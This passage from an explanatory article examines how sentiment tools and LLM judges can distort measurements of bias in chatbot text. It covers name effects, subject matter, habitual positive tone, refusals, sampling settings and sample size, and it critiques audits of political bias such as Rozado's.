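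Toxicity scores are never negative, but dividing by a tiny average causes the same problem. GPT-2's texts about Sikhism scored 18 times as toxic as its texts about Hinduism when the continuations were ten tokens long, but 3.8 times as toxic at forty tokens. BOLD has only 12 openings about Hinduism, so a few texts could greatly change the result.

The disagreement between the toxicity tools does not depend on DistilBERT, so the general warning still holds, but the table is weaker evidence about sentiment tools in particular. Akyürek and colleagues recommend that researchers publish a table like this one, covering several tools, settings and sets of openings, with human judgments for some of the texts. Those judgments would show which tool to trust, but the column for them is empty in their own example.

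Some studies report much better agreement. *VLBiasBench* (2024), a bias test for models that respond to images, used a tenth of its material on race to rank models twice, once by VADER's scores and once by ChatGPT's. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.978. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) replaced a RoBERTa sentiment classifier with VADER, and the ranking of 22 language models stayed broadly the same.

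These results are compatible with those of Akyürek and colleagues because they concern a different comparison. A ranking of models can stay the same when the tool changes if the models differ a lot and the tool makes similar errors on all of them. A comparison between women and men within one model usually involves a much smaller gap, and the two sets of texts contain different words that the tool may score wrongly. A tool can therefore be good enough to show which of 22 models scores worst on a bias test, but not whether a particular model favours women.

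### Changing the length and the settings

Tools that add up word ratings, such as VADER, are sensitive to the length of a text. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* uses VADER scores to judge the "degree of conviction" in the reasons that AI agents gave for their votes. An agent whose word ratings add up to 3 gets a score of 0.61. If it makes the same points twice, the sum is 6 and the score is 0.84, so it appears more convinced although it has only written more. To correct for this, Liu and colleagues included sentence length and variety of vocabulary in their statistical model, so that they compared responses of similar length.

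In the GPT-3 experiment, length mattered less than the choice of tool. With the BOLD openings, VADER's ratio stayed between 1.19 and 1.27 for continuations of 10 and 30 tokens at both temperatures tested. With the templates, the ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.04 at one temperature and from 0.98 to 1.07 at the other in the longer texts. These changes are small, but they cross 1, so a researcher who reported only which group was favoured would have reached opposite conclusions at the two lengths. Thirty tokens is very short compared with a chatbot's answer.

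The temperature controls how often a model chooses less likely words. The model gives each candidate word a raw number, divides it by the temperature and converts the results into probabilities, as a classifier does for its labels. If two words have raw numbers of 2 and 1, the first is 2.7 times as likely as the second at a temperature of 1, and 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. Two other settings limit the list of candidates. Top-k keeps the k most likely words, and top-p adds words from the most likely down until their probabilities add up to p.

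Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, varied these three settings for GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar open model. They generated 100 one-sentence texts per prompt at each setting, then measured the share that VADER rated as negative in sentiment and the share with negative regard. As they varied top-k, the share of GPT-2's texts with negative regard ranged from 16.5% to 36.8% for texts about Asian people and from 17.4% to 36.3% for texts about Christians.

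The sampling settings could also change which group received more positive sentiment scores. For GPT-2, the ranking of Christians and Muslims reversed at a top-p of about 0.65. For GPT-Neo, the ranking of Black and White people reversed at a top-k of about 250.

More varied text was usually more negative about every group, but the increase was larger for groups that had started with less negative text. When the researchers raised GPT-2's temperature, negative regard rose from 15.6% to 28.1% for women and from 26.6% to 32.9% for men, so the gap shrank from 11 percentage points to 4.8. A company could therefore make a model look fairer on this measure just by raising the temperature, even though the texts about both groups became more negative.

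*Societal Biases in Language Generation* (2021) used GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet to compare methods that search for a likely text with methods that pick words at random. The two kinds of method gave similar outcomes on measures that compare groups with one another. This seems to contradict the results above, but changing the settings within each method could still change the outcome, and Dhamala and colleagues tried values far from the usual ones. At common settings, scores may vary less than their ranges suggest.

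Evidence from newer models is less direct because it does not involve sentiment scores. *DIF* (2025), a test of implicit bias based on multiple-choice questions, found that changing the temperature added a lot of noise to the bias scores, with no clear pattern across models. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of bias in a Nepali context, found that models' agreement with biased statements rose from 0.36 to 0.43 as the temperature went from 0 to 1, while measures based on text the models wrote fluctuated without a steady trend. So there is no simple correction for temperature, and a study has to state its settings and preferably repeat the comparison at several of them.

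### How many texts are enough?

A second run produces different texts even at fixed settings. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* notes that its scores may vary between runs, although the researchers fixed the settings where they could. It recommends averaging several runs and reporting the uncertainty.

*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) estimated how many repetitions a prompt needs. The researchers asked each model the same question 300 times, choosing one likely to produce varied answers about emotions. They then drew samples of different sizes from these answers and looked for the size at which the samples no longer differed significantly, which averaged 190. This may be too low, because samples of 190 from a pool of 300 share many answers unless the researchers put each answer back before drawing the next. The result also covers only one question and one kind of rating, so it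 can't serve as a general rule.

The number of texts a study needs depends mainly on the size of the gap the researcher wants to detect. Suppose VADER's scores for paragraphs about miners and teachers have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. With 20 paragraphs per group, the gap between the averages has a standard error of 0.16, so even a gap of 0.3 could be due to chance. With 200 per group, the standard error is 0.05, and the same gap is clearly not due to chance alone. To have an 80% probability of detecting a gap of 0.05, the researcher would need about 1,600 paragraphs per group.

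Generating more texts from the same prompts helps only up to a point, because the gap may also differ from one prompt to another. Let τ be the standard deviation of the gap across prompts, σ the standard deviation of scores within a prompt, m the number of pairs of prompts and n the number of texts per prompt. The standard error of the average gap is then

√(τ² / m + 2σ² / (m × n))

With τ = 0.2, σ = 0.5, ten pairs of prompts and 20 texts per prompt, the standard error is 0.081. Raising the number of texts per prompt to 1,000 reduces it only to 0.064. Keeping 20 texts per prompt but using 100 pairs of prompts reduces it to 0.025 and adds less than a fifth as many texts. A study with tens of thousands of texts can therefore be less repeatable than a much smaller one if the larger one uses only a handful of prompts.

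## What changes a score besides the opinion expressed?

Generating more texts reduces the effect of chance, but it does not remove influences that shift all the scores for one target in the same direction. Three such influences are common. The target's name may itself affect the score, the subject may require grim or cheerful words, and the model may write in much the same tone about everything.

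### When only the name changes

If a name appears mostly in training texts that people labelled negative, a classifier will treat the name as slight evidence for a negative label. This hardly affects the score of a sentence full of praise or blame, but in "Darnell has two children", the name may be almost the only evidence the classifier has.

Word lists are less prone to this problem because they contain few names. VADER scores both "Amanda has two children" and "Darnell has two children" as zero. But it ignores capitals, so "Joy has two children" scores 0.59.

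*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) reports the largest early test of how names affect scores. Fifty teams in a competition built programs to score the emotions in tweets, then ran them on 8,640 extra sentences without being told why. The researchers had made these sentences from eleven templates, such as "The conversation with ___ was heartbreaking", which they filled with typically African American or European American first names and with pairs such as "my mom" and "my dad". The teams submitted 219 sets of scores, of which only 36 measured sentiment and the rest measured the strength of anger, fear, joy or sadness.

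Of the 36 sentiment programs, 29 consistently gave higher scores to sentences with European American names, and 4 did the reverse. Sentences about women and girls got higher scores from 22 programs, and sentences about men and boys from 9. Most of the programs that showed no significant difference were also poor at scoring real tweets, so a researcher could not pick an unbiased one and expect it to work well.

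The differences were usually tiny, averaging about 0.01 for race and 0.02 for gender on a scale from 0 to 1, although one pair of sentences that differed only in gender got scores 0.34 apart. Average differences this small could not produce the 0.31 gap between the invented paragraphs about miners and teachers, but they could produce many of the small gaps that become statistically significant in studies with tens of thousands of texts. The gender differences also tended to be larger in sentences without emotional words, which is a concern when scoring the mild prose of chatbots.

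Those programs are now mainly of historical interest, but newer models have the same problem. *BTC-SAM* (Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 sentiment models that were popular on Hugging Face and needed no further training. It used language models to write sentences about people from various groups, then made versions that differed only in the group. A model failed a test if the label changed between versions or the score moved by more than 0.2. The average failure rate was about 6% for gender, 11% for race, 17% for religion and 21% for disability. These rates don't show that the models handle disability worse than gender, because each gender test had two versions and each disability test had up to four, and one odd version was enough to fail.

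Small changes in wording also affected the results. One sentence about a man or woman immersed in coding showed no bias, but some models gave different results for the man and the woman when the sentence began with "Immersed in coding". A researcher therefore can't measure the effect of a name once and subtract the same amount from every text.

### Politicians' names

A classifier has many chances to learn associations with names from political texts. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Emotion Inference Models*, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) audited a Polish classifier their own laboratory had built. They entered the names of 24 well-known politicians alone and got scores from 42.3 to 56.6 on a 0-to-100 scale. Party and gender together accounted for about two thirds of the variation. Politicians from the ruling coalition scored lowest, about six points below those from the centrist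 Koalicja Obywatelska.

To find the cause, the researchers removed 459 texts that mentioned these politicians, less than 6% of the training data, and retrained the classifier. The six-point gap shrank to about 1.5 points. Some of the remaining gap may have come from texts they could not remove, such as tweets about the late president Lech Kaczyński, the twin brother of a politician in the test.

Plisiecki and colleagues blame the 20 people who labelled the training texts, arguing that their political views influenced the labels. The evidence is mixed. All 15 labellers who answered a questionnaire said gay people should be free to live as they choose, yet politicians from Konfederacja, a party on the right to far right, also scored about six points above the ruling coalition. The labellers may have disliked the government more than they disliked the right. Posts about the government may also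 have been angrier, in which case a classifier would learn the same association even from fair labels. In either case, the classifier would apply the mood of old posts to new texts that mention the same people.

LLM judges have this problem too, even when the request names a target. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) took 450 sentences from European news, split equally between positive, neutral and negative sentiment towards a politician. They put each of 1,319 politicians' names into every sentence and had seven LLMs label the sentiment towards the named person in six languages, which produced nearly 25 million labels.

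They measured inconsistency with entropy, which is zero if a sentence gets the same label whatever the name. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of names that get each of the three labels, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃)

If a model labels a sentence neutral with 90% of names and negative with the other 10%, the entropy of its labels is 0.47 bits. The maximum is 1.58 bits, when the names split evenly among the three labels. The average entropy over all the sentences was above zero for all 42 combinations of model and language.

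Sentences about politicians from the left and centre got more positive labels than the same sentences about politicians from the right and far right, especially in English, French and Spanish. The larger Qwen and Llama models showed this pattern more strongly than the smaller ones, although larger models were also more accurate overall. A researcher who chooses a model by accuracy alone could therefore pick the one whose labels depend most on the politician's name.

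Some of this variation may be reasonable. One of the sentences criticizes a politician for deciding to meet a brutal dictator, and a reader might take that differently if the politician is a peace negotiator. But a researcher measuring what a chatbot's text expresses about a politician doesn't want the label to depend on what the judge learned elsewhere. An audit that uses an LLM to label text about named politicians needs some evidence that the differences it finds don't come from the judge.

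### Masking the name before scoring

One remedy is to replace the name with a placeholder such as "XYZ" before scoring the texts, as Sheng and colleagues did before showing texts to their labellers. If the tool has learned no associations with the placeholder, the placeholder should not affect the score. Even if it is slightly odd, it is equally odd in both sets of texts, so it should not bias the comparison between them.

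Elbouanani and colleagues had GPT-4 invent a name for each politician that suited someone of the same gender, country and year of birth, then repeated the experiment with the invented names. The labels became more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate, and most of the difference between left and right disappeared. But the invented names still revealed gender and origin. Women's names got slightly more positive labels than men's, and Russian and other non-Western names got more negative ones. "Vladimir" was especially common among the invented names with the lowest scores.

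A neutral placeholder would remove those clues from the name but leave others in the text. A pronoun can show gender, and a title such as "the former chancellor of Germany" could refer to only a few people. Kardkovács and colleagues found that their language models often indicated religion by mentioning a place of worship or clothing, such as a turban or a kippah. In the study of miners and teachers, replacing "miners" with "XYZ" does little to hide the group if the next sentence is about the day the colliery closed. Removing all such clues would remove much of the paragraph's subject matter.

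Masking is incomplete if the program replaces "Harris" but misses "the vice president", because the text still identifies the target. If the program replaces two people's names with the same placeholder, an LLM judge may be unable to determine who criticized whom. Distinct placeholders, such as "Person A" and "Person B", avoid that problem.

Instead of hiding the name, the researcher can measure its effect by swapping it in the finished texts. She takes the 200 paragraphs about teachers, changes "teachers" to "miners" without altering anything else, and scores them again. Suppose she gets these averages:

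| Paragraphs written about | Group named in the text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | Teachers | 0.62 |
| Teachers | Miners | 0.57 |
| Miners | Miners | 0.31 |

The first two rows contain the same paragraphs, so 0.05 of the original 0.31 gap comes from how the tool scores the word. The last two rows name the same group, so the remaining 0.26 comes from what the model wrote. She should also make the opposite swap, from miners to teachers, because the effect of a word may depend on the text around it. Some of the swapped sentences will be absurd, such as one about miners marking homework, but the tool can usually still score them.

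### Subjects that need grim words

The 0.26 may come from the subject matter rather than from opinion. Paragraphs about miners mention accidents, illness and closures, which call for negative words whatever the writer thinks of miners. The same is true of paragraphs about war, crime and slavery. A historian who condemns slavery and an apologist who excuses it both have to use the word "slavery", which VADER rates as strongly negative.

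In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) had models of several sizes complete openings such as "People would describe the Black person as". They picked out the words that occurred unusually often with each racial group and looked up the sentiment of those words in a list. "Black" had the lowest score in five of the seven models. The researchers warned that texts about slavery are often negative, so their method could associate a group with negative sentiment because of the history it has suffered.

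In the Polish audit, Plisiecki and colleagues also placed their 24 names in neutral sentences and in sentences with a political context. The average score was 54.4 in the neutral sentences and 45.7 in the political ones. That difference of 8.7 points is larger than the gap of about six points between the parties when the classifier saw only names. The names also made less difference in the political sentences, where the standard deviation between politicians was 1.29 points, compared with 4.35 in the neutral ones.

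Researchers often try to control for subject matter by changing only the target in the prompt. Huang and colleagues did this for all 406 pairs of occupations in their study and averaged the distances between the two sets of scores in each pair.

Swapping the target in a prompt, unlike swapping it in a finished text, also changes the rest of the text being scored. When "Libya is" becomes "Iceland is", the request is otherwise the same, but the model writes about a country with a different climate and recent history. A large distance therefore shows that the model writes about Libya and Iceland in different tones, but not why.

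Researchers can separate tone from subject by specifying the subject in the prompt. For example, they could ask for a paragraph about each group's pensions, choir or annual dinner, or about a grim subject that applies to both, such as a bus crash on an outing, rather than about miners and teachers in general. If the gap in scores remains, subject matter is a less likely explanation. Subtracting the score of a reference text, as Haq and Saldías did, has a similar aim for targets on which suitable texts exist.

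### Is equal tone the right standard?

Huang and colleagues call a model fair if the distance between its scores for two targets is below a chosen threshold. They acknowledge that ideal behaviour is hard to specify, and suggest that laws or regulators might define it. Their measure therefore shows how far a model departs from equal tone, but someone else has to decide whether equal tone is desirable.

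For some targets, the generated text should clearly be equally positive. If the only information in a prompt is that Adam or Jamal has started a new job, nothing justifies a gloomier story for one than for the other. The same is true of most first names, and of groups when the request has nothing to do with group membership.

Equal tone makes much less sense for countries, historical figures or governments. An accurate paragraph about a country at war will probably contain more negative words than one about a country at peace. A model could equalize the two by leaving out the war or adding negative details about the peaceful country, but neither change would improve the text.

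A model can produce the same tone for prompts about bakers and accountants by ignoring the occupation altogether. Huang and colleagues checked for this when they retrained their models to reduce sentiment bias. In their news-trained model, 9.9% of the continuations originally mentioned the occupation in the prompt. After the strongest version of one retraining method, only 1.8% did. A second method, which targeted sentiment more directly, kept the text more relevant for the same reduction in bias, but its strongest version still lowered the share to 2.4%. Some of the reduction in bias therefore came from the models writing less about the people they were asked about.

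One objection to treating subject matter purely as a nuisance is that the choice of subject may itself be the bias. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026), three models wrote imaginary interviews with African Americans from various cities. The prompts asked for life stories and everyday experiences and didn't mention poverty or crime, but absent fathers, gangs, economic hardship and basketball as a way out came up repeatedly in a sample of the interviews. A researcher who corrected the scores for these grim subjects would remove the effect of the stereotype she ought to find.

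Whether to control for subject matter depends on the research question. A researcher who wants to know whether a model describes the same event more harshly when it happens to one group should hold the event constant. If she wants to know whether the model presents one group's life as grimmer overall, she should let the model choose the subject. She should then also count how often each subject comes up, because the number of interviews that mention gangs is much easier to interpret than a lower sentiment score.

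### Models that write more positively than people

A model's usual tone can affect scores even when the name and the subject do not. Much of the evidence suggests that this tone is more positive than human writers', with several exceptions.

Dunlap and McCoy used VADER to score each sentence in their interviews and invented tweets, and in real interviews and tweets by speakers of African American English. The next table shows the average scores. Its last column gives the average sentence length in the interviews, calculated from the published totals.

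| Writer | Average VADER score | Characters per interview sentence |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.135 | 60 |
| Gemma | 0.146 | 68 |
| Llama | 0.160 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.260 | 92 |

Only GPT-4o's score stood out, while Gemma's and Llama's were close to the human average, so this comparison doesn't support the idea that all models write much more cheerfully than people. The model is called GPT-4o in the study's results but GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, in its methods section. That model's total is also labeled as words in the methods section, which would make its sentences implausibly long, so it is treated as characters in the table.

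The writers rank in the same order in both columns. Real interviews are full of short replies that contain no rated words and score zero, whereas the prompts asked the models for a continuous story. Some of GPT-4o's lead may therefore come from sentence length, although four writers are too few to establish a pattern. Despite their high average score, GPT-4o's stories also included some of the same stereotyped themes as the others.

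Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, had eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek play the participants in chatrooms. They compared about 179,000 simulated messages with 320,000 messages from two collections of human chats. VADER scored every model's messages as more positive than those in both human collections, except that OpenAI's o3 did not differ significantly from one of them. Messages from the two models designed for step-by-step reasoning, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, scored as less positive than those from the other six.

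With one of the Llama models, the tone became steadily more positive as groups grew from five participants to 32, the largest size tested. A cheerful tone in a large network of AI agents may therefore partly reflect the number of agents replying to one another.

Training may explain some of this positivity. Developers often ask people which of several answers to a request they prefer, then train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. Bian and colleagues found that in two large collections of such choices, the preferred answers had higher VADER scores than the rejected ones. This is consistent with people rewarding a pleasant tone, but it is only a correlation. If people also preferred longer answers, VADER would tend to score the preferred answers higher just for their length.

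Similar results appear when models play particular people. Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025), in *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*, put the same questions about politics, religion and gender in Bangladesh to people from eight groups and to models playing members of those groups. The researchers scored the answers with a list that rates words for happiness from 1 to 9. The models averaged 5.99 and the people 5.60. The models used words such as "harmony" and "freedom" more often, and "violence" and "corruption" less often. A model's habitual tone can therefore affect its score through subject matter, when its answers focus on the less painful parts of a topic.

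*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied how much of an imaginary person's profile a language model wrote. Some profiles contained only census data. In others, the model added an income, political views or a life story. TextBlob's sentiment scores rose as the model contributed more detail. A rise from near zero is unsurprising because facts such as age and state contain few emotional words, but the added detail could equally have made the profiles more negative.

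When Kardkovács and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 for short stereotyping sentences to test sentiment tools, 78% to 93% of the sentences were positive. The researchers had to ask explicitly for opposites and negations to get enough negative ones.

### When editing makes a text more emotional

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise each of 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The models increased the proportion of positive words by 37% to 54% and the proportion of negative words by 24% to 38%. The students' revisions usually changed either proportion by less than 5%.

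An edit of this kind can push a score in either direction. Suppose it increases the number of positive words by 45% and negative words by 30%. An essay with 30 positive and 10 negative words would then have about 44 and 13, increasing its surplus of positive words from 20 to about 31. An essay with 10 positive and 30 negative words would have about 15 and 39, increasing its surplus of negative words from 20 to about 25. Both scores would move further from neutral even if neither author's opinion had changed.

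Opinions did change in a separate experiment by the same researchers, in which 100 people wrote essays about whether money leads to happiness. An LLM judge classified the essays as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was about 69% higher among people who relied heavily on a language model than among people who wrote without one. A language model's help may therefore make the wording more emotional but the opinion less definite, which would make tone a poor measure of stance.

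In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked several models to improve argumentative texts, including essays from the same collection about self-driving cars. The English texts became more negative on their sentiment measure, an even clearer exception to the tendency toward positivity, while a set of short German arguments became much more positive. The two studies used different models, instructions and ways of scoring sentiment, so it is hard to tell why their results differ. If editing adds both positive and negative words, two tools could easily differ in which increase they weight more heavily.

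Habitual tone depends on the model, the task, the language and probably the tool. Researchers should measure it for the model they are studying, ideally by having the model write about several uncontroversial subjects. If its paragraphs about car parks and stationery average 0.5, a score of 0.5 for a paragraph about a politician does not indicate approval.

### How a cheerful tone hides differences

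A shared positive tone can shrink the difference between two groups' sentiment scores, because the scores have an upper limit and texts near it have little room to differ. If the tone added the same amount to every final score, it would cancel out when the researcher subtracted one group's average from the other's.

Suppose the word ratings add up to 1 in a typical paragraph about miners and 3 in one about teachers. VADER gives scores of 0.25 and 0.61, a gap of 0.36. Now suppose the model adds the same encouraging remarks to both paragraphs, which raises each sum by 6. The scores become 0.88 and 0.92, and the gap falls to 0.04. The model's words about teachers are still 2 points more favourable, but a researcher would probably report that it treats the groups alike.

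Comparing labels can hide even more. Both paragraphs in this example are labelled positive with or without the extra remarks, so their labels would show no difference. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 would separate them again, but if a researcher chose that cut-off after seeing the scores, the difference could just as easily be a product of the choice.

Averaging sentence scores avoids most of the compression, but remarks that appear in both groups' texts still reduce the gap between them. If each paragraph has k sentences about the group and m sentences of general encouragement, the gap shrinks to k / (k + m) of its size. With six sentences about the group and two of encouragement, a gap of 0.20 becomes 0.15. If one model adds two sentences of encouragement and another adds six, the second will appear less biased even if both models write about the groups in the same way.

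Subtracting the model's usual score doesn't restore the lost difference. In the VADER example, subtracting 0.8 from both scores leaves 0.08 and 0.12, which are still only 0.04 apart. The researcher has to remove the shared remarks before scoring, or use a measure that doesn't reach its limit so soon, such as the raw sum of the ratings divided by the number of words.

### Refusals and polite formulas

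Chatbots often praise the question, offer further help or wish the user well. These courtesies can raise a model's scores even though they have nothing to do with the target. VADER rates "happy" at 2.7, "please" at 1.3 and "free" at 2.3, so the closing line "I'm happy to explain further. Please feel free to ask" adds 6.3 to a text's sum. Adding that line to a bleak paragraph with a sum of -5 raises its score from -0.79 to 0.32 and changes its label from negative to positive.

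The wording of a refusal also changes its score. VADER gives "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" a score of -0.47, mostly because it reverses the positive rating of "help" after "can't". If the chatbot adds "I'd be happy to suggest another topic", the score rises to 0.46. Neither reply expresses an opinion about the person or group the user asked about. A classifier trained on tweets or film reviews may score these replies differently from VADER, since such texts contain few refusals to learn from.

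Refusals matter most when a model refuses more often for one target than for another. Suppose it refuses 10% of requests about one politician and 2% of requests about a second, using the short refusal that scores -0.47. Its other answers average 0.60 for each politician. The overall averages are then 0.49 and 0.58, and the gap of 0.09 comes entirely from the difference in refusal rates.

The remedy is to identify refusals before scoring, label them separately, as *IssueBench* does, and report how many there were for each target. Leaving them out of the average is sensible, but it can make answers about the more often refused target look milder, as may have happened with Gemma's refusals in Haq and Saldías's study. Researchers can check for this by also comparing only the prompts the model answered for both targets.

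Polite formulas are easier to handle because they vary little and usually come at the start or end of an answer. A researcher can read a few dozen answers, list the recurring phrases and delete them from every text before scoring. She should apply the list equally to all targets and keep it short, so that it removes "That's a great question", which is about the user, but not "she is a great listener", which may be praise the study is trying to measure.

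## What have sentiment scores shown about political opinion in chatbots?

Audits of political bias face most of these problems at once. Politicians have famous names and very different records, and chatbots are guarded when writing about them. The results also reach a wider public than most sentiment research, so mistakes matter more.

### Texts about 290 public figures

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, published Rozado's audit in January 2025. It covers 20 conversational models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Rozado gave each model 15 neutral requests about each of 290 people, which produced 4,350 texts per model. The people were US presidents, senators, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists, and the leaders of other Western countries. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each text's sentiment towards the person as negative (-1), neutral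 (0) or positive (+1).

On average, the models wrote more positively about people on the left than about people on the right. Rozado calls the asymmetry "stark" but shows its size only in a chart. Sentiment towards people on the right also varied more. Base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots, showed a much smaller gap in the same direction. Rozado had also trained one model to lean left and another to lean right, and both scored as expected. The method can therefore detect a strong lean either way, although this doesn't show that a score of zero is neutral.

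GPT-4o-mini judged the sentiment towards a named person, so each score has a known target. This is a clear advantage over running VADER on whole paragraphs, but a labelling model can still mistake bad news about people for criticism of them. *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025), a study of how politicians talk about one another, guards against this by instructing its model to judge sentiment about the politicians themselves, "not about their situations or conditions".

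Rozado describes no human check of the sentiment labels. Elbouanani and colleagues found that LLM judges tend to label a sentence more positively when it names a politician from the left, so such a check would have been useful. A judge's own political slant may matter too. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), models told to play a strongly political role agreed less with the correct sentiment labels on a set of 30 topics.

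Differences in the public record could also explain part of the gap. A request for the most important facts about a politician with a criminal conviction should produce some negative sentences. But one such person has little effect on the average. With 145 people on each side, moving one of them from +1 to -1 lowers that side's average by only 0.014. A large gap would require many people on the right to have worse records, or the models to write more about their failings. Rozado's design can't separate these explanations, but comparing senators with similar careers, or subtracting the score of a reference text about each person, would help.

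### Leaders, parties and ideologies in Europe

In *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, Rozado used the same labelling model on texts about politics in the 15 most populous European countries. The table shows the average sentiment for conversational models. It also shows the gap for base models where Rozado reports one.

| Target | Left | Right | Gap | Gap in base models |
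|---|---|---|---|---|
| National leaders, 2000–2022 | +0.48 | +0.36 | 0.12 | not given |
| Six largest parties per country | +0.71 | +0.15 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Mainstream ideologies | +0.79 | +0.24 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Far left and far right | +0.06 | -0.77 | 0.83 | 0.28 |

The sentiment gap in favour of the left is small for leaders, and Rozado found no consistent pattern across countries. The gap for parties is more than four times as large. A simple preference for the left does not easily explain this difference.

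One possible reason is that people who win national office mostly come from large, established parties, while a list of the six largest parties also includes radical ones. Alternative for Germany, for example, has been monitored by Germany's domestic intelligence service as a suspected extremist group, and an accurate description of it will contain negative material. Analysing mainstream and radical parties separately would show how much of the gap this explains.

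The public record does less to justify the last row. Far-left governments killed millions of people in the twentieth century, so a neutral average for the far left needs explaining. The models may have associated "far left" with present-day protest parties and "far right" with neo-Nazis, but the scores don't show which subjects the models wrote about.

Rozado's conclusion that sentiment towards the far left was "mostly neutral" does not follow from an average of +0.06. With labels of -1, 0 and +1, the average is the share of positive texts minus the share of negative ones. It would be 0.06 if 6% of the texts were positive and the rest neutral, and also if 53% were positive and 47% negative.

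To justify automatic labelling, the analysis cites evidence that language models annotate text about as well as people do. This general evidence can't show how well GPT-4o-mini performs on descriptions of European parties.

A Swedish study avoided the problem of parties' reputations by asking about policies instead. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), researchers had six models carry out 77 writing tasks on 107 political issues, such as whether to lower taxes. They labelled about 148,000 texts as positive, negative or neutral towards each proposal and compared the labels with the parties' positions. The texts favoured no single party, and most models were near the middle of Swedish politics. Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, differed markedly on migration, crime and gender. The study shows that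 writing warmly about a party and supporting its policies are separate findings, but it doesn't refute the European analysis, because it tested newer models than Rozado did and covered only one country.

### Eighty limericks

In *Is Chat Gpt Biased Against Conservatives?*, McGee (2023) describes an earlier and much cruder test, in which ChatGPT wrote 80 limericks about well-known Americans. McGee concluded that ChatGPT favoured liberals in at least some cases. In *ChatGPT Hobbyists*, a critique of the test, Card reports that all ten limericks about Donald Trump were negative and all ten about Joe Biden were positive.

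Chance is very unlikely to explain that split. If someone shuffled ten positive and ten negative limericks and dealt ten to each man, one man would get all the positive ones about once in 92,000 tries. But the result covers only two men, and generating a thousand more limericks about them wouldn't show how the chatbot writes about other liberals and conservatives.

The test covered only 14 people, and Card points out that the two sides were poorly matched. The liberals were mostly politicians, while the conservatives included several television hosts and a Supreme Court justice. Both sides also had exceptions. All five limericks about Greg Gutfeld, a libertarian host, were positive, and Card read most of those about Hunter Biden as negative. McGee had noticed the pattern before enlarging the sample, so the early limericks are poor evidence for it.

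McGee apparently labelled the limericks by reading them, not with a sentiment tool, so the labels concerned the right target. The weakness is that McGee was the only reader and already suspected the answer. McGee published all 80 limericks, so anyone can label them again.

### How independent are the four methods?

Rozado's main defence of the 2025 audit is that its conclusion doesn't depend on sentiment alone. Three other methods also put most chatbots on the left:

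| Method | Material | How Rozado scored it | Check described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan phrases | Policy recommendations and texts about people | Counts of two-word phrases | Ratings of news outlets |
| Policy viewpoints | The same policy recommendations | GPT-4o-mini | None |
| Sentiment | The same texts about people | GPT-4o-mini | None |
| Political tests | Answers to three online tests | GPT-3.5 Turbo matched answers to options | Some inspection by hand |

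The phrase method uses 1,000 phrases typical of Democrats in Congress, such as "minimum wage", and 1,000 typical of Republicans, such as "balanced budget". It compares how often a model uses each phrase with how often each party does. The comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two sources use the phrases in the same proportions and grows as they differ. The score is then

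JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

A negative score means the model's language is closer to the Democrats'. In the audit's best validation, Rozado tested this method on a million articles from 48 news outlets, and the scores correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' politics.

Even so, the method measures vocabulary, and an essay against raising the minimum wage still uses a Democratic phrase. Rozado also suggests that Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English, which would make ordinary prose look left-leaning.

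The policy and sentiment methods both use GPT-4o-mini to label texts, so they can share its errors. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models labelling news often label neutral articles as left-leaning. If GPT-4o-mini does the same with policy recommendations and also rates texts about left-wing politicians too positively, both methods will show a left lean even if the texts have none. The phrase counts and political tests don't depend on GPT-4o-mini, so they are better corroboration, even though the phrase counts come from the same texts.

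The policy method's questions may also be biased. A reader commenting on the European analysis argues that people on the left more often tell governments what to do, so asking for policy recommendations invites left-wing answers. For example, someone who thinks the state should do less about housing has little to put in a list of ways to improve housing policy.

Rozado could reply that a biased judge should have given the base models a similar gap. In the European results, the base models' gap for parties was 0.13, compared with 0.56 for chatbots. If the judge's error were the same for both kinds of text and the base models had no lean, the judge would account for less than a quarter of the chatbots' gap. This argument is good but not decisive, because base models often write incoherently, and a judge may label incoherent text neutral whatever name it contains.

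Rozado ranked the models by converting each method's results to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a model is from the average for all models, and then averaging each model's z-scores. If the judge makes every model look 0.2 points further left, the average also moves by 0.2 and the z-scores stay the same, so a constant error can't affect the ranking. It could still affect the more important claim that chatbots in general lean left. The ranking can't support that claim because z-scores only compare models with one another.

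### Asking 10,007 Americans

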